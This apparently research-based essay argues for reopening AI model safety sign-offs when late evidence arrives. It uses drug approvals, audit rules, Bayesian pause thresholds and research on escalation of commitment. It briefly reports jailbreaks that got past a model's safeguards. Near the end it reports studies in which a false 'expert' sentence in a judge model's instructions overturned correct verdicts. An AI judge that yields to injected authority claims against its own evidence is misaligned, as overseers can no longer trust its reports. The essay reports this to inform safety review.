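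On 25 July 2024, the European Medicines Agency's committee recommended refusing approval for lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug. The agency's *Approval of the marketing authorisation for Leqembi (lecanemab)* (2024) gives the reasons. In the main trial, 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's received either lecanemab or a placebo. After 18 months, patients on lecanemab had worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point dementia scale, compared with 1.66 points on placebo. The committee considered this difference too small to justify the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. Most patients with these abnormalities had no symptoms, but some had serious events. The risk was highest in people with two copies of a gene variant called ApoE4.

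Eisai asked for a re-examination and proposed to exclude patients with two copies. When it reanalysed the trial without those 274 patients, the rate of swelling among treated patients fell from 12.6% to 8.9%, and the rate of small bleeds fell from 16.9% to 12.9%. In the narrower group, the placebo rates were 1.3% for swelling and 6.8% for small bleeds. The drug still showed a benefit, with patients worsening by 1.22 points on the drug and 1.75 on placebo.

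On 14 November 2024, the committee recommended authorisation for people with one copy of the variant or none. It attached these conditions:

- Doctors may prescribe the drug only through a controlled access programme.
- Patients need a brain scan before treatment starts and before the 5th, 7th and 14th doses.
- The company must give doctors a guide, a checklist and training, and give patients an alert card.
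- The company must run a safety study and an EU-wide registry of treated patients.

The Commission normally issues its decision 67 days after an opinion, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation)* (2024), so this one was expected around 20 January 2025. Alzheimer Europe's *European Commission asks the EMA to consider new safety information on lecanemab* (2025) reported that the drug's makers, Eisai and Biogen, announced on 31 January that the Commission had instead sent the committee two questions. The first was whether safety information that had become available since November required an update to the opinion, and the second was whether the safety measures were worded clearly enough for people to carry them out correctly.

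BioCentury's *Safety of Alzheimer's therapy again under scrutiny at EMA's CHMP* (2025) called the request "an uncommon move". Doctors in the United States and Japan were already prescribing lecanemab. The companies maintained that its safety record there matched the approved labels, according to BioPharma Boardroom's *Eisai and Biogen Provide Update on Lecanemab's EU Regulatory Review*. The agency's public notices did not describe the new information.

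On 27 February, the agency announced that the November opinion did not need updating. Medthority's *CHMP Reaffirms Lecanemab* (2025) relays a company statement that the committee reached this answer by consensus. The agency's assessment report has an appendix for members who disagreed with the majority, so the earlier assessment had been more contested. A member who had opposed authorisation could have joined the February consensus without changing their mind about the drug, by agreeing that the new information made no difference.

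The Commission then put the authorisation to a standing committee of member-state representatives, who voted "no opinion", meaning there was no sufficient majority either way. On 1 April, the companies announced that the Commission was referring the matter to an appeal committee, which it would convene within four weeks of the vote (Alzheimer Europe, *The European Commission refers lecanemab decision to Appeal Committee*, 2025). The Commission granted the authorisation on 15 April 2025 (European Medicines Agency, *Leqembi*).

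That was 152 days after the committee's opinion, or 85 days longer than usual. Reconsidering the evidence was a fairly small part of the delay. The committee answered the Commission's questions 27 days after they were announced, and the vote, the appeal and the final decision took another 47 days.

Safety monitoring continued after the authorisation. In a review of the six months to 5 July 2025, the European Medicines Agency's safety committee considered three deaths from large brain bleeds. The drug stayed on the market, but the committee concluded that the patient leaflet needed updating to match the doctors' information and the patient card, which already warned that such events could be life-threatening.

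### Who can reopen, and who judges

ISA 560 states a test for auditors, and anyone who knows the facts can argue about whether a case passes it. The Commission first asked the medicines committee whether the new information required an update. Outsiders cannot judge whether the committee answered well unless they know both what the information was and what would have been enough to require an update.

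The medicines procedure lets more parties force a review. Under ISA 560, the auditor who signed the report decides whether a new fact passes the test, and investors have no way under the standard to make her reopen it. In the lecanemab case, the Commission, which had not written the scientific opinion, could question the committee and withhold the authorisation until it had answers. The member states could then also hold up the decision, although they were voting on the same scientific opinion.

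In both fields, the original reviewers judge the new evidence. This saves time because they know the file, but people tend to defend judgements they have already made. The committee did reverse itself in November, but by then Eisai had narrowed its request to a safer group of patients, so the committee could recommend authorisation without conceding that it had been wrong in July. Updating its opinion in February would have meant admitting that its latest one no longer held. Its answer may well have been right, but no one can check this from the public record.

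### What carries over to AI models

The counterfactual test would fit an AI company's safety framework with little change. If someone finds a jailbreak in the first week, the company asks whether the reviewers might have demanded a stronger classifier or a smaller launch if they had known about it. If so, it reopens the sign-off. The test would also cover the version that is easier to jailbreak but no more capable, which doesn't meet Google DeepMind's conditions for a full reassessment. The reviewers need to have recorded what they relied on. Otherwise they have to guess what they would have done when they already know the consequences of their answer.

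The test would also need to cover facts that did not exist at signing, such as an attack method invented later. An audit report is an opinion on the accounts of a finished year, whereas an AI sign-off permits use that continues for months. The company should therefore also ask whether its reviewers would approve the model today.

For the same reason, AI companies should not copy the rule that auditors can stop searching once they have signed. Accounts don't change after they are issued, and another audit usually follows within a year, but a released model keeps producing new evidence, much of it in logs that only the developer can read. Better examples to follow are the patient registry and periodic safety reviews in medicines regulation, and the red team that Clymer and colleagues would keep working after launch.

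Limited re-dating would suit the small repairs that companies make to their safeguards. A sign-off could read "24 March, except the cyber classifier, retested 9 April", which would show readers what the company had checked again. But a software change such as a new system prompt may alter behaviour that nobody thought to retest, whereas an accountant can trace a £5 million write-off through the accounts line by line. Before retesting only one part, a company should have evidence that the change does not affect the rest.

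An auditor's power to withdraw her report is harder to transfer, because it depends on her working for a separate firm. If OpenAI's leadership overrules its Safety Advisory Group, the framework gives the group no regulator to notify and no public report to withdraw. Outside testers whose results appear in a system card are more like auditors. They could announce that their results no longer support the release, if their contracts allowed it.

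The medicines committee took 27 days, close to the four weeks between OpenAI's first Critical finding on Astra and the launch, so a review of that length is feasible before release. The Commission's wait delayed lecanemab for patients who might have benefited, but nobody in the EU was taking it under the pending authorisation. If a model is already in use, its users are exposed to any risk while the review continues. The company could follow the American rule for long investigations by telling users at once that the earlier approval no longer stands and restricting the affected functions until it has an answer.

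## How to weigh late evidence against the cost of delay

Under the auditors' rules, a fact that might have changed an approval is enough to reopen it. The reviewers of an AI model must then decide whether to hold the launch while they investigate. Their decision depends on how likely the model is to be unsafe, how much harm it would do if it is, and what would be lost by delaying the launch.

### From a probability to a decision

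The company that signed off on 24 March plans to launch on 31 March. Suppose its reviewers believed at sign-off that the model had a 2% chance of doing serious harm under the approved conditions. On 26 March, an outside tester reports that a safeguard fails in a way nobody had seen before.

The weight of this report depends on how much more likely it is to arrive if the model is unsafe than if it is safe. Suppose half of unsafe models would get such a report at this stage. Suppose 5% of safe models would too, because testers make mistakes and good safeguards also have flaws. If 20 of every 1,000 models with sign-offs like this one are unsafe, then 10 of those 20 would get a report, as would 49 of the 980 safe models. About 17% of the models with a report (10 of 59) would therefore be unsafe.

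Bayes' rule gives the same answer using odds, the chance that the model is unsafe divided by the chance that it is safe:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the model is unsafe than if it is safe, here 50% ÷ 5% = 10. Multiplying the old odds of 2 to 98 by 10 gives new odds of 20 to 98, which is a probability of 20 ÷ 118, again about 17%.

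Let C be the cost of a pause, H the loss from releasing an unsafe model, and p the probability that the model is unsafe. Assume for now that a pause settles the question. If the company pauses, it loses C whatever it finds. If it launches, it loses H with probability p. It should therefore pause when

p × H > C, which is the same as p > C ÷ H

If releasing an unsafe model costs 20 times as much as a pause, the company should pause when the probability that the model is unsafe exceeds 5%. That probability is now 17%, so the company should hold the launch. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives almost the same rule but counts the cost of a delay only when the delay proves unnecessary, which lowers the threshold to 4.8%.

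If the report had been only twice as likely to come from an unsafe model as from a safe one, the odds that the model was unsafe would have risen to 4 to 98, or about 4%, and the launch could have gone ahead. A second, independent report of the same strength would double the odds to 8 to 98, or about 7.5%, which would be enough to stop the launch. A company that assessed and dismissed each report separately would miss this combined effect, so someone has to keep a running total of the evidence.

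### How strong is the evidence?

The running total should include each finding only once. If a second tester repeats the first one's prompt, or a newspaper writes up the original report, the probability stays at 4%. Findings can also overlap partially. Kaur counts a hundred prompts from one expert, each adapted to the last answer, as one trial. A test set built from templates, with 25 variants of each and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, carries about as much information as a set of independent prompts 29% of its size.

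How strong the evidence from a failure is also depends on what the reviewers relied on. Suppose they approved the model because they thought it couldn't do some dangerous task. If testers would mistakenly report a success for 5% of incapable models, and would almost always report one for a capable model, a reproduced success has a likelihood ratio of about 20 in favor of the model being capable. Earlier clean tests do little to offset this, because a capable model may rarely show the ability in ordinary testing.

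If the reviewers instead approved the model because harmful answers were rare, a single harmful answer may mean little. Kaur compares two models, one of which gives harmful answers twice as often as the other. If the worse model gives one harmful answer per 1,000 prompts, it is 1.54 times as likely as the better model to give exactly one in a 520-prompt test. If its rate is one per 100 prompts, a single harmful answer in that test is evidence that the tested model is the better one, because the worse one would give about five on average.

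The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5 was partly about a likelihood ratio. The US government restricted the model after Amazon researchers got past its safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If so, the finding was about as likely whether or not Fable 5 was unusually dangerous, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1. Anthropic and other companies have since proposed a four-part severity score for jailbreaks that includes comparison with existing tools.

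Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That is a good argument against giving this finding much weight. But a likelihood ratio of 1 only leaves the earlier probability unchanged, and does not show that it was acceptable. If every leading model had a 10% chance of causing a disaster, a standard that halted them all would be correct.

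Companies can measure some of these ratios by trying a test on cases where they already know the answer. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes such a trial of a method for detecting drug side effects in the records of about eight million health plan members. The method found the known harms of four of five drugs and raised no alarm for two drugs chosen as harmless controls. Two controls are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, but an AI company could run its jailbreak tests on dozens of model versions whose safeguards are known to be strong or weak.

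### What moves the threshold

The 5% threshold falls if the pause is shorter. If a two-day check can settle the question instead of a full four-week investigation, and the losses from delay are proportional to its length, the threshold for the check is about 0.4%.

The probability that a model is unsafe must be higher to justify a pause if the pause may not resolve the question. Suppose four weeks of work would expose an unsafe model only one time in four. The pause would then prevent a quarter of the expected harm, the threshold would rise to 20%, and a 17% probability that the model is unsafe would no longer justify pausing. A company that cannot find out whether its model is safe can still release it to fewer people, or not at all, and should weigh those options too. Otherwise, the higher threshold would favour companies that are bad at checking their models.

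A pause can also give engineers time to fix a known fault. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Two months later, Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards and said it might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Such delays are expensive. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead.

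The timing of a pause also matters if its lessons may not carry over to later models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a year-long pause in AI development, assuming a 75% chance of catastrophe without one. If all the knowledge carries over, pausing immediately is best and cuts that chance by about 60 percentage points. If only half carries over, and safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve, it is best to start the pause nine months later. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, but test results may similarly fail to carry over between versions of a model, so a company holding a release has reason to test the version it intends to launch.

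The threshold is lower when harm cannot be reversed. A company that hosts its model can withdraw it, which limits H to the damage done before withdrawal plus the cost of withdrawing. Released weights cannot be withdrawn. If releasing them would make H ten times larger, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the original 2% would have been too high for a sign-off even without any late evidence.

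Waiting is valuable because a company can launch later but cannot always undo a launch. But some facts emerge only through use. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) models a regulator who can learn an activity's effects only by allowing it, and who must pay if she later reverses it. The paper concludes that she should block an activity in advance only if she expects it to do net harm and reversing it would be expensive enough.

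For example, suppose a product has an 80% chance of producing a benefit of 1 in its first month and a 20% chance of doing harm of 6. The expected result for that month is a loss of 0.4. The regulator then knows which kind of product it is. A good one will produce a further benefit of 5, and she will reverse the approval of a bad one. Approval is therefore worth −0.4 + (0.8 × 5) = 3.6, minus 20% of the loss that a reversal would cause. If that loss is less than 18, she should approve the product even though she expects it to do net harm in the first month.

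This reasoning supports trying out a chatbot feature that may annoy people, but not releasing a model that might help someone kill thousands in its first month, because the developer would learn of the danger too late. Ottaviani and Wickelgren also point out that firms can deliberately make their decisions harder to reverse, and suggest that Facebook did so by integrating its platform with WhatsApp's. An AI company whose customers cannot easily switch models would have a similar argument against withdrawing one, which is a reason to be stricter before launch.

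### When delay costs lives or security

A pause can harm people outside the company. Suppose a four-week delay leaves hospitals and banks with software flaws that the model would have found, and the resulting damage is three times the commercial cost. C is then four times as large, the threshold rises to 20%, and the company should launch at 17%.

Dozens of cybersecurity experts and executives made this argument in an open letter while Fable 5 was offline. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* illustrates it with Mozilla, whose Firefox team used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities that it later fixed. The example shows what defenders can gain from such tools, but it doesn't measure what they lost in June, because Mythos Preview wasn't one of the two suspended models. Anthropic's comparison also weakens the argument a little. If older models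 could find the flaws in the Amazon report, defenders could still find similar flaws without Fable 5.

A company can avoid part of the cost of delay by giving defenders access first. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models a period of early access for defenders before open weights are released. In the model in *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), the best length for a window before release shrinks as the cost of delay rises and grows with the size of the advance in capability. Reviewers should therefore estimate the cost of delay separately for each group of users, since a hospital's security team can have access while the general release is on hold.

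### False alarms and cheap first steps

A company that stops a release for every alarming report will often stop by mistake. Suppose 20 independent reports arrive about a safe model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly stopping its release. The chance of at least one false stop is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To keep that overall chance at 5%, the company would have to cut the chance for each report to about 0.26%, and it would then miss more real dangers.

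Researchers who monitor vaccines face the same problem because they test the data repeatedly as it arrives. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* explains that they set one overall limit on false positives and use up part of it at each test. They also treat an early alarm as provisional, because the first data is sparse, and recommend following it up with a larger study.

Reassuring results should be counted too. If all 20 reports are independent tests for the same fault, and each test has the likelihood ratio of 10 used earlier, every clean result roughly halves the odds that the fault exists. One alarm among 19 clean results is then almost certainly false. If the reports concern 20 different faults, the clean results aren't evidence about the fault that raised the alarm, and someone has to check it.

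In medicine, that check often never happens. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* looked for studies confirming 56 suspected side effects and found none. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* reviewed 18 rapid studies of vaccine safety, and two-thirds of them reported no rigorous follow-up of the signals they detected. Without follow-up, a false alarm can keep a good product under suspicion for years, and a real warning can be ignored.

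The response to heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination went better, according to *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence*. After individual case reports from Israel and the United States, researchers compared the number of cases with the number normally expected and used rapid analyses they had planned in advance.

The same arithmetic supports starting with a short hold and a retest. As before, a full pause counts as a loss of 1 and an unsafe release as a loss of 20. A two-day hold with a retest counts as a loss of 0.1. The retest flags 90% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If it flags the model, the company begins a full pause. Otherwise, the company launches the model.

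| Chance that the model is unsafe | Expected loss: launch now | Expected loss: full pause | Expected loss: retest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 7.5% | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 17% | 3.40 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 40% | 8.00 | 1.00 | 1.32 |

The retest is the best choice when the probability of a safety problem is between about 1.2% and 29%. Below that range, it costs more than it saves, and above it, the company should go straight to a full pause. Pauker and Kassirer (1980) proposed the same structure for doctors in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, arguing that they should order a test only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds.

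If the probability is 17%, a failed retest raises it to about 65%, and a clean one lowers it to about 2%, where it started. The weak report that left the probability at 4% didn't justify a full pause, but it does justify two days of testing. The original 2% justifies the testing too, so the reviewers should have run this test before signing if they had known about it. Reviewers often don't know which test to run until the late report arrives.

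Reviewers also learn more from a retest if they look at the actual result as well as whether the model passed. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that treating a graded test as a yes or no leads doctors to test too little. If an AI company allows a safeguard to fail on up to 10% of attempts, failure rates of 1% and 9% both pass, but the company has more reason for concern at 9%.

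Before launch, a two-day retest may not delay the release. The company in the example received its report five days before the launch date. After launch, the equivalent first step is to restrict the affected function for two days.

### Who has to prove what

People who want to release a model normally have to show that it is safe before it is approved. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a developer's policy that requires this. After approval, the burden of proof may shift to people who want to stop the release, who would have to show that the model is unsafe. This shift matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because whoever has the burden of proof then loses.

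Signing off on an AI model does not make it safer, so sign-off alone cannot justify a lower standard afterward. But *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) shows that a lower standard for staying on the market than for entering it can be rational. In the paper's model, a planner tests a product, introduces it once she is confident enough, and keeps learning while people use it. She withdraws it only if her confidence falls below a second, lower level. When her confidence is between the two levels, she keeps a product on the market that she would not introduce. Testing before introduction exposes nobody to harm, so she can wait for more evidence before introducing the product. Withdrawal, however, is permanent in the model and ends the learning.

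Much of this does not carry over to AI. Withdrawal need not be permanent. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, less than three weeks after suspending it. The company can also keep testing a model it has withdrawn. A somewhat lower standard can still be reasonable for a released model if customers depend on it and months of use have revealed no serious problem. Neither reason applies between sign-off and launch, when nobody is using the model yet, so reviewers should require the same confidence on 30 March as on 24 March.

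Businesses also want approvals they can rely on. Ottaviani and Wickelgren find that the threat of reversal can deter firms from useful projects, and that a regulator may sometimes do better by promising not to reconsider. This is a reason to publish in advance the conditions for reopening an approval, but a poor reason to ignore evidence of severe harm, which would be a large social loss in their model.

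American law on animal drugs avoids most of the shift. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved enrofloxacin, an antibiotic sold as Baytril, for chickens and turkeys, but later proposed to withdraw the approval because using the drug was producing resistant bacteria that could infect people. According to the FDA's *Final Decision of the Commissioner*, the agency's veterinary centre only had to present new evidence that raised "serious questions" about safety. The manufacturer, Bayer, then had to show the drug was safe. The centre didn't have to prove that anyone had been harmed, and the Commissioner excluded evidence about the drug's economic benefits as irrelevant.

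Even so, the withdrawal was slow. The FDA proposed it on 31 October 2000, and it took effect on 12 September 2005, according to the agency's *Enrofloxacin for Poultry; Final Decision on Withdrawal of New Animal Drug Application* (2005). The approval remained in force in the meantime, so Bayer could keep selling the drug for poultry while it tried to prove its case. For an AI model, a rule keeping the affected function off during the review would matter more than which side has the burden of proof.

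### Are the probabilities just guesses?

An obvious objection is that nobody knows these numbers. There aren't 1,000 comparable models from which to calculate the 2%, and reviewers could easily disagree about whether a report has a ratio of 2 or 10. Putting guesses into a formula may make a decision look more scientific than it is.

A company that refuses to estimate the chance of a mistake still implies an estimate when it decides whether to launch. If it launches when a mistake would cost 20 times as much as a pause, it is acting as if that chance were below 5%. Writing the estimate down lets colleagues challenge it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) defends its estimates of cyber harm on similar grounds. It presents the structure of the calculation as its main result and calls for historical data and audits to replace the assumed values.

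Rough estimates are often enough to make the decision. If the original probability was between 1% and 5%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises it to between 9% and 34%, and the company should delay the launch in every case. With a ratio of 2, the range is 2% to 10%, which includes values on both sides of the threshold. The reviewers' disagreement about the original probability then affects the decision, and a retest would be more useful than another meeting.

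The objection is much stronger for very rare disasters. If the harm is a million times the cost of a pause, the decision depends on whether its probability is above or below one in a million, and no one can estimate that reliably. More testing may not help. Kaur considers a model that could be either of two versions, one twice as prone to a harmful behaviour as the other. Kaur calculates that if the behaviour is rarer than about one in 70,000 prompts, even 100,000 prompts that don't trigger it would not halve the odds that the model is the worse version. Reviewers must then rely on other evidence, such as how the safeguards work or whether the model has the skills needed to cause the harm.

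Reviewers can also easily skew their estimates once they know which value would stop the launch. Kaur would have developers publish their threshold, along with the loss ratio and prior odds behind it. If the reviewers record those figures in the sign-off on 24 March, they cannot adjust them two days later to keep the launch date. They still have to judge how strong the new evidence is, so the company should also ask someone who did not sign to judge it.

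## Sunk costs and commitment in people who review

A company has good reason to ask someone who did not sign off on a model to judge late evidence about its safety. People sometimes stick with a course of action they chose, or invest more in it, despite later evidence against it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. A reviewer who does this would confirm a sign-off that a newcomer with the same file would retract.

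Several pressures can make reviewers reluctant to revise a sign-off: money already spent, responsibility for the first decision, a public promise, a deadline, and the habit of reading new evidence in light of an earlier verdict. These pressures need different remedies. For example, a new reviewer has no earlier decision to defend but may face the same launch date.

### Money already spent

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that nobody can get back. Suppose the company that plans to launch on 31 March has spent $200 million training its model. The revenue from launching and the harm the model might do are relevant to the launch decision, but the $200 million isn't, because it is gone either way. A reviewer who argues that the company can't let a $200 million training run go to waste is basing the decision on a sunk cost.

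Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested how often sunk costs sway people's decisions, mostly with questionnaires for students in Ohio and Oregon. In one experiment, students imagined running an airline that had spent 90% of a $10 million research budget on a plane that radar could not detect. A competitor then began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the rest of the budget to finish their plane. Only 10 of 60 other students would have spent $1 million to start such a plane against the same competitor. Arkes and Blumer then raised the price to $10 million, in case $1 million had suggested a shoddy product, and again 10 of 60 agreed.

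The earlier spending also changed what people believed. Students who had already invested put the plane's chance of financial success at 41% on average, compared with 34% among those who had not invested. A safety review could easily miss this kind of bias because it would enter through the probability estimate. Suppose an unbiased estimate of the chance that a model is unsafe is 10%, and attachment to the project lowers the estimate by seven points, to 3%. That is below the 5% threshold in the earlier example, so the reviewers would launch, sincerely believing they had followed their own rule.

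In another of the questionnaires, students imagined that a bankrupt competitor had offered them an excellent printing press for $10,000. Of those told they had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 77% said they would buy it, compared with 53% of those told they had just spent the money on a different press. A company that has recently paid for a new classifier may be similarly reluctant to replace it with a better one.

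Arkes and Blumer also ran a field experiment at a university theatre, where they randomly gave some buyers of a $15 season ticket a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against about 3.3 in each discount group. The sample was only 54 people, and the groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays.

Later experiments have found much smaller effects. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, point out that theatregoers might have taken a higher price as a sign of better plays. In their online experiment, 1,806 people bought a ticket to a paid counting task, knowing in advance that the price would be set randomly at $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50. People stayed at the task for about 14 minutes on average, and paying $2 more kept them there 1.1 minutes longer, a very small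 effect (0.09 standard deviations). The researchers also varied how long YouTube users had to watch an advert before a video, and found no overall effect on how long they watched the video.

Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found the usual sunk cost bias when people answered questions about imaginary projects, but the reverse when they made actual investments in the experiment. The more participants had invested at first, the less likely they were to continue. A preprint, *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, describes the behavioural evidence, as opposed to survey evidence, as limited and inconsistent.

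Questionnaire results on sunk costs vary. Arkes and Blumer asked 61 students to choose between two ski trips they had already paid for, and 54% chose the more expensive one although they expected to enjoy it less. When they put the same question to 181 other students, only 34% did. So past spending probably puts little pressure on a safety reviewer, who in most cases did not spend the money.

### Responsibility for the first decision

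A reviewer is responsible for the sign-off she signs. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) reports the experiment that began this field. Barry Staw gave 240 business students the role of a financial executive. Half of them chose which of a company's two divisions would receive $10 million for research, and the other half learned that a predecessor had chosen. All of them then read how the chosen division had performed over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two. To strengthen the sense of responsibility, Staw had the students who made both decisions write their names on each page.

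Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave the same division an average of $13.1 million, while the other three groups averaged between $8.4 million and $9.2 million. People therefore gave more money after bad news only if they had made the original choice. Staw explained this as an attempt to justify that choice.

Later tests of the finding have had mixed results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts. Białek and colleagues (2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. The atlas records the other attempt, by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support. In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) redesigned the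 task to meet the standards of experimental economics. They found that people responded differently to bad news when they had made the first investment and the news meant a financial loss.

Arkes and Blumer's results weakly support this. When they described the airline in the third person instead of casting the student as its president, the share of students who would finish the plane fell from 85% to 64%. But students who had won the ski trips in a radio contest chose the more expensive trip about as often as students who had paid.

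Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, pooled several decades of such studies. Decision-makers escalated their commitment more when they were personally responsible, when their self-image was threatened, and when the project was close to finished. More experienced and more confident people also escalated more, which is a problem for any company that relies on its senior reviewers to be immune. People escalated less when they had information about other uses for the money. Pooled results can still overstate an effect if researchers publish their successes more readily than their failures, and the later replications suggest some caution about the size of this one.

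### Public commitment

People can also lose others' respect by reversing a decision. Umphres (2020) asked 2,754 American adults to rate decision-makers across four experiments and a replication. Participants rated people who persisted after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than people who stopped. When there had been no earlier investment, they rated the people who stopped higher. A reviewer who stands by a doubtful sign-off may therefore be right that her colleagues would respect her less for retracting it, and a company that wants retractions would have to give more respect to the people who make them.

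In the analysis by Sleesman and colleagues, public evaluation of a decision had little connection with escalation of commitment. Among the social factors, the strength of the group's identity mattered most. If that holds for AI companies, loyalty to the team that built the model could influence reviewers more than publicity does.

This pressure is hard to identify. OpenAI's early statement that it would eventually release Astra may have made a negative verdict harder to reach, but the statement set no date, so OpenAI could still delay the release without contradicting itself.

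### Deadlines

A deadline can distort a review even when nobody has an earlier decision to defend. Since 1992, American law has given the FDA target dates for finishing its reviews of new drugs. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals then bunched in the weeks just before those dates.

A study compared drugs approved in the last two months before the review deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds that a drug would later be withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high in the deadline group. The odds of a later "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were 4.4 times as high. Both figures are very uncertain because such events are rare. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA officials disputed the data in a letter to the journal that published the study.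 Difficult drugs may also take longer to review, and so reach the deadline more often, however carefully the reviewers work.

If the deadline causes some of the harm, replacing the reviewer would not remove that harm, because the new reviewer in the earlier example would still have only five days before the launch. Relieving the pressure would require a movable launch date or a retest short enough to finish in that time.

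### Reading new evidence through an earlier verdict

Reviewers are right to take their earlier verdict into account, but only once. In the earlier example, they put the chance of a serious safety problem at 2%, and a report with a likelihood ratio of 10 raised it to 17%. The 2% already reflects their confidence in the model. Suppose a reviewer reasons that the model is known to be safe, so the tester probably made a mistake. She treats the ratio as 2, arrives at 4%, and lets the launch go ahead. She has used her confidence twice, first to set the starting odds and again to discount the report.

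In *Stuck in the Past*, Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) studied why managers persist with failing new products. Taking part in the first decision might lead a manager to persist directly, or it might distort how she reads new information. Her earlier beliefs might also distort her reading whether or not she took part. The results favoured this last explanation. Misusing earlier beliefs was enough to make managers persist, even if they had not made the first decision. A newcomer who starts by absorbing the old team's optimism could make the same mistake.

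The best direct test on expert reviewers did not find that they anchor on their initial scores. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) asked 108 researchers to review a scientific paper. One group scored a flawed version, then received a correction and could revise their scores. The other group saw only the corrected version. Anchoring should have kept the first group's revised scores below the second group's scores.

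After the flaw was corrected, a randomly chosen reviewer from the group that had seen it was as likely to have given the higher overall score as a randomly chosen reviewer from the other group. The result for the paper's evaluation section was almost the same. This is evidence that experts can change their minds when shown that a problem has been fixed. However, the flaw had lowered the first group's overall scores only modestly, so anchoring could have had only a small effect. The reviewers were also moving from criticism to approval of a stranger's work after an unambiguous correction, whereas a safety reviewer has to move from approval to doubt, often because of a report that might be wrong.

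### Language models as reviewers

Developers increasingly use language models to judge the work of other models, so part of a review may not involve anyone who could feel committed to an earlier decision. The judging models have related weaknesses, though these follow a different pattern from those of people.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave a version of Staw's task to OpenAI's o4-mini. Acting alone, the model did the opposite of Staw's students. After a bad result, it gave the failing division less of the $20 million if it had made the first choice itself ($4.65 million) than if it had not ($5.18 million). Escalation was far more common when two instances of the model deliberated. It occurred in 99.2% of trials when the two were equals, and in 46.2% when one advised and the other decided.

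The figures for the pairs need caution, because the averages for the two arrangements imply that about 73% of the money went to one particular division overall, but the paper reports 49%. In another study, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over two decades, and it gave that division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. The role included stock options tied to the division, and Barkett and colleagues ran no comparison without such pressures, so the model may just have been playing a character with good reasons to favour the division.

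A model can stick to an earlier answer even when nothing is at stake. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. The models then saw a second prompt, which in most cases contained advice from a fictitious other model, and answered again. Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it could not. The difference disappeared when the prompt presented the first answer as another model's. Part of the gap is harmless, because seeing the first answer also suppresses the random variation that occurs when a model answers the same question twice. Despite their tendency to keep their first answers, the models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them.

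A verdict from a human authority is harder for a model to set aside. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as judges of whether an AI agent had completed a task. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. Adding a false sentence to the instructions, saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict, overturned up to 40% of the verdicts a judge had otherwise got right. Even a remark from someone who admitted having "only skimmed" the work overturned about one in ten.

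In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models, the judge checked the evidence, reached the right conclusion in its own words and then deferred to the expert, so lack of investigation was not the main problem. These two models were also more likely to give way when they had investigated for longer. Telling a judge that a fault was present swayed it much more than asking it to check for one.

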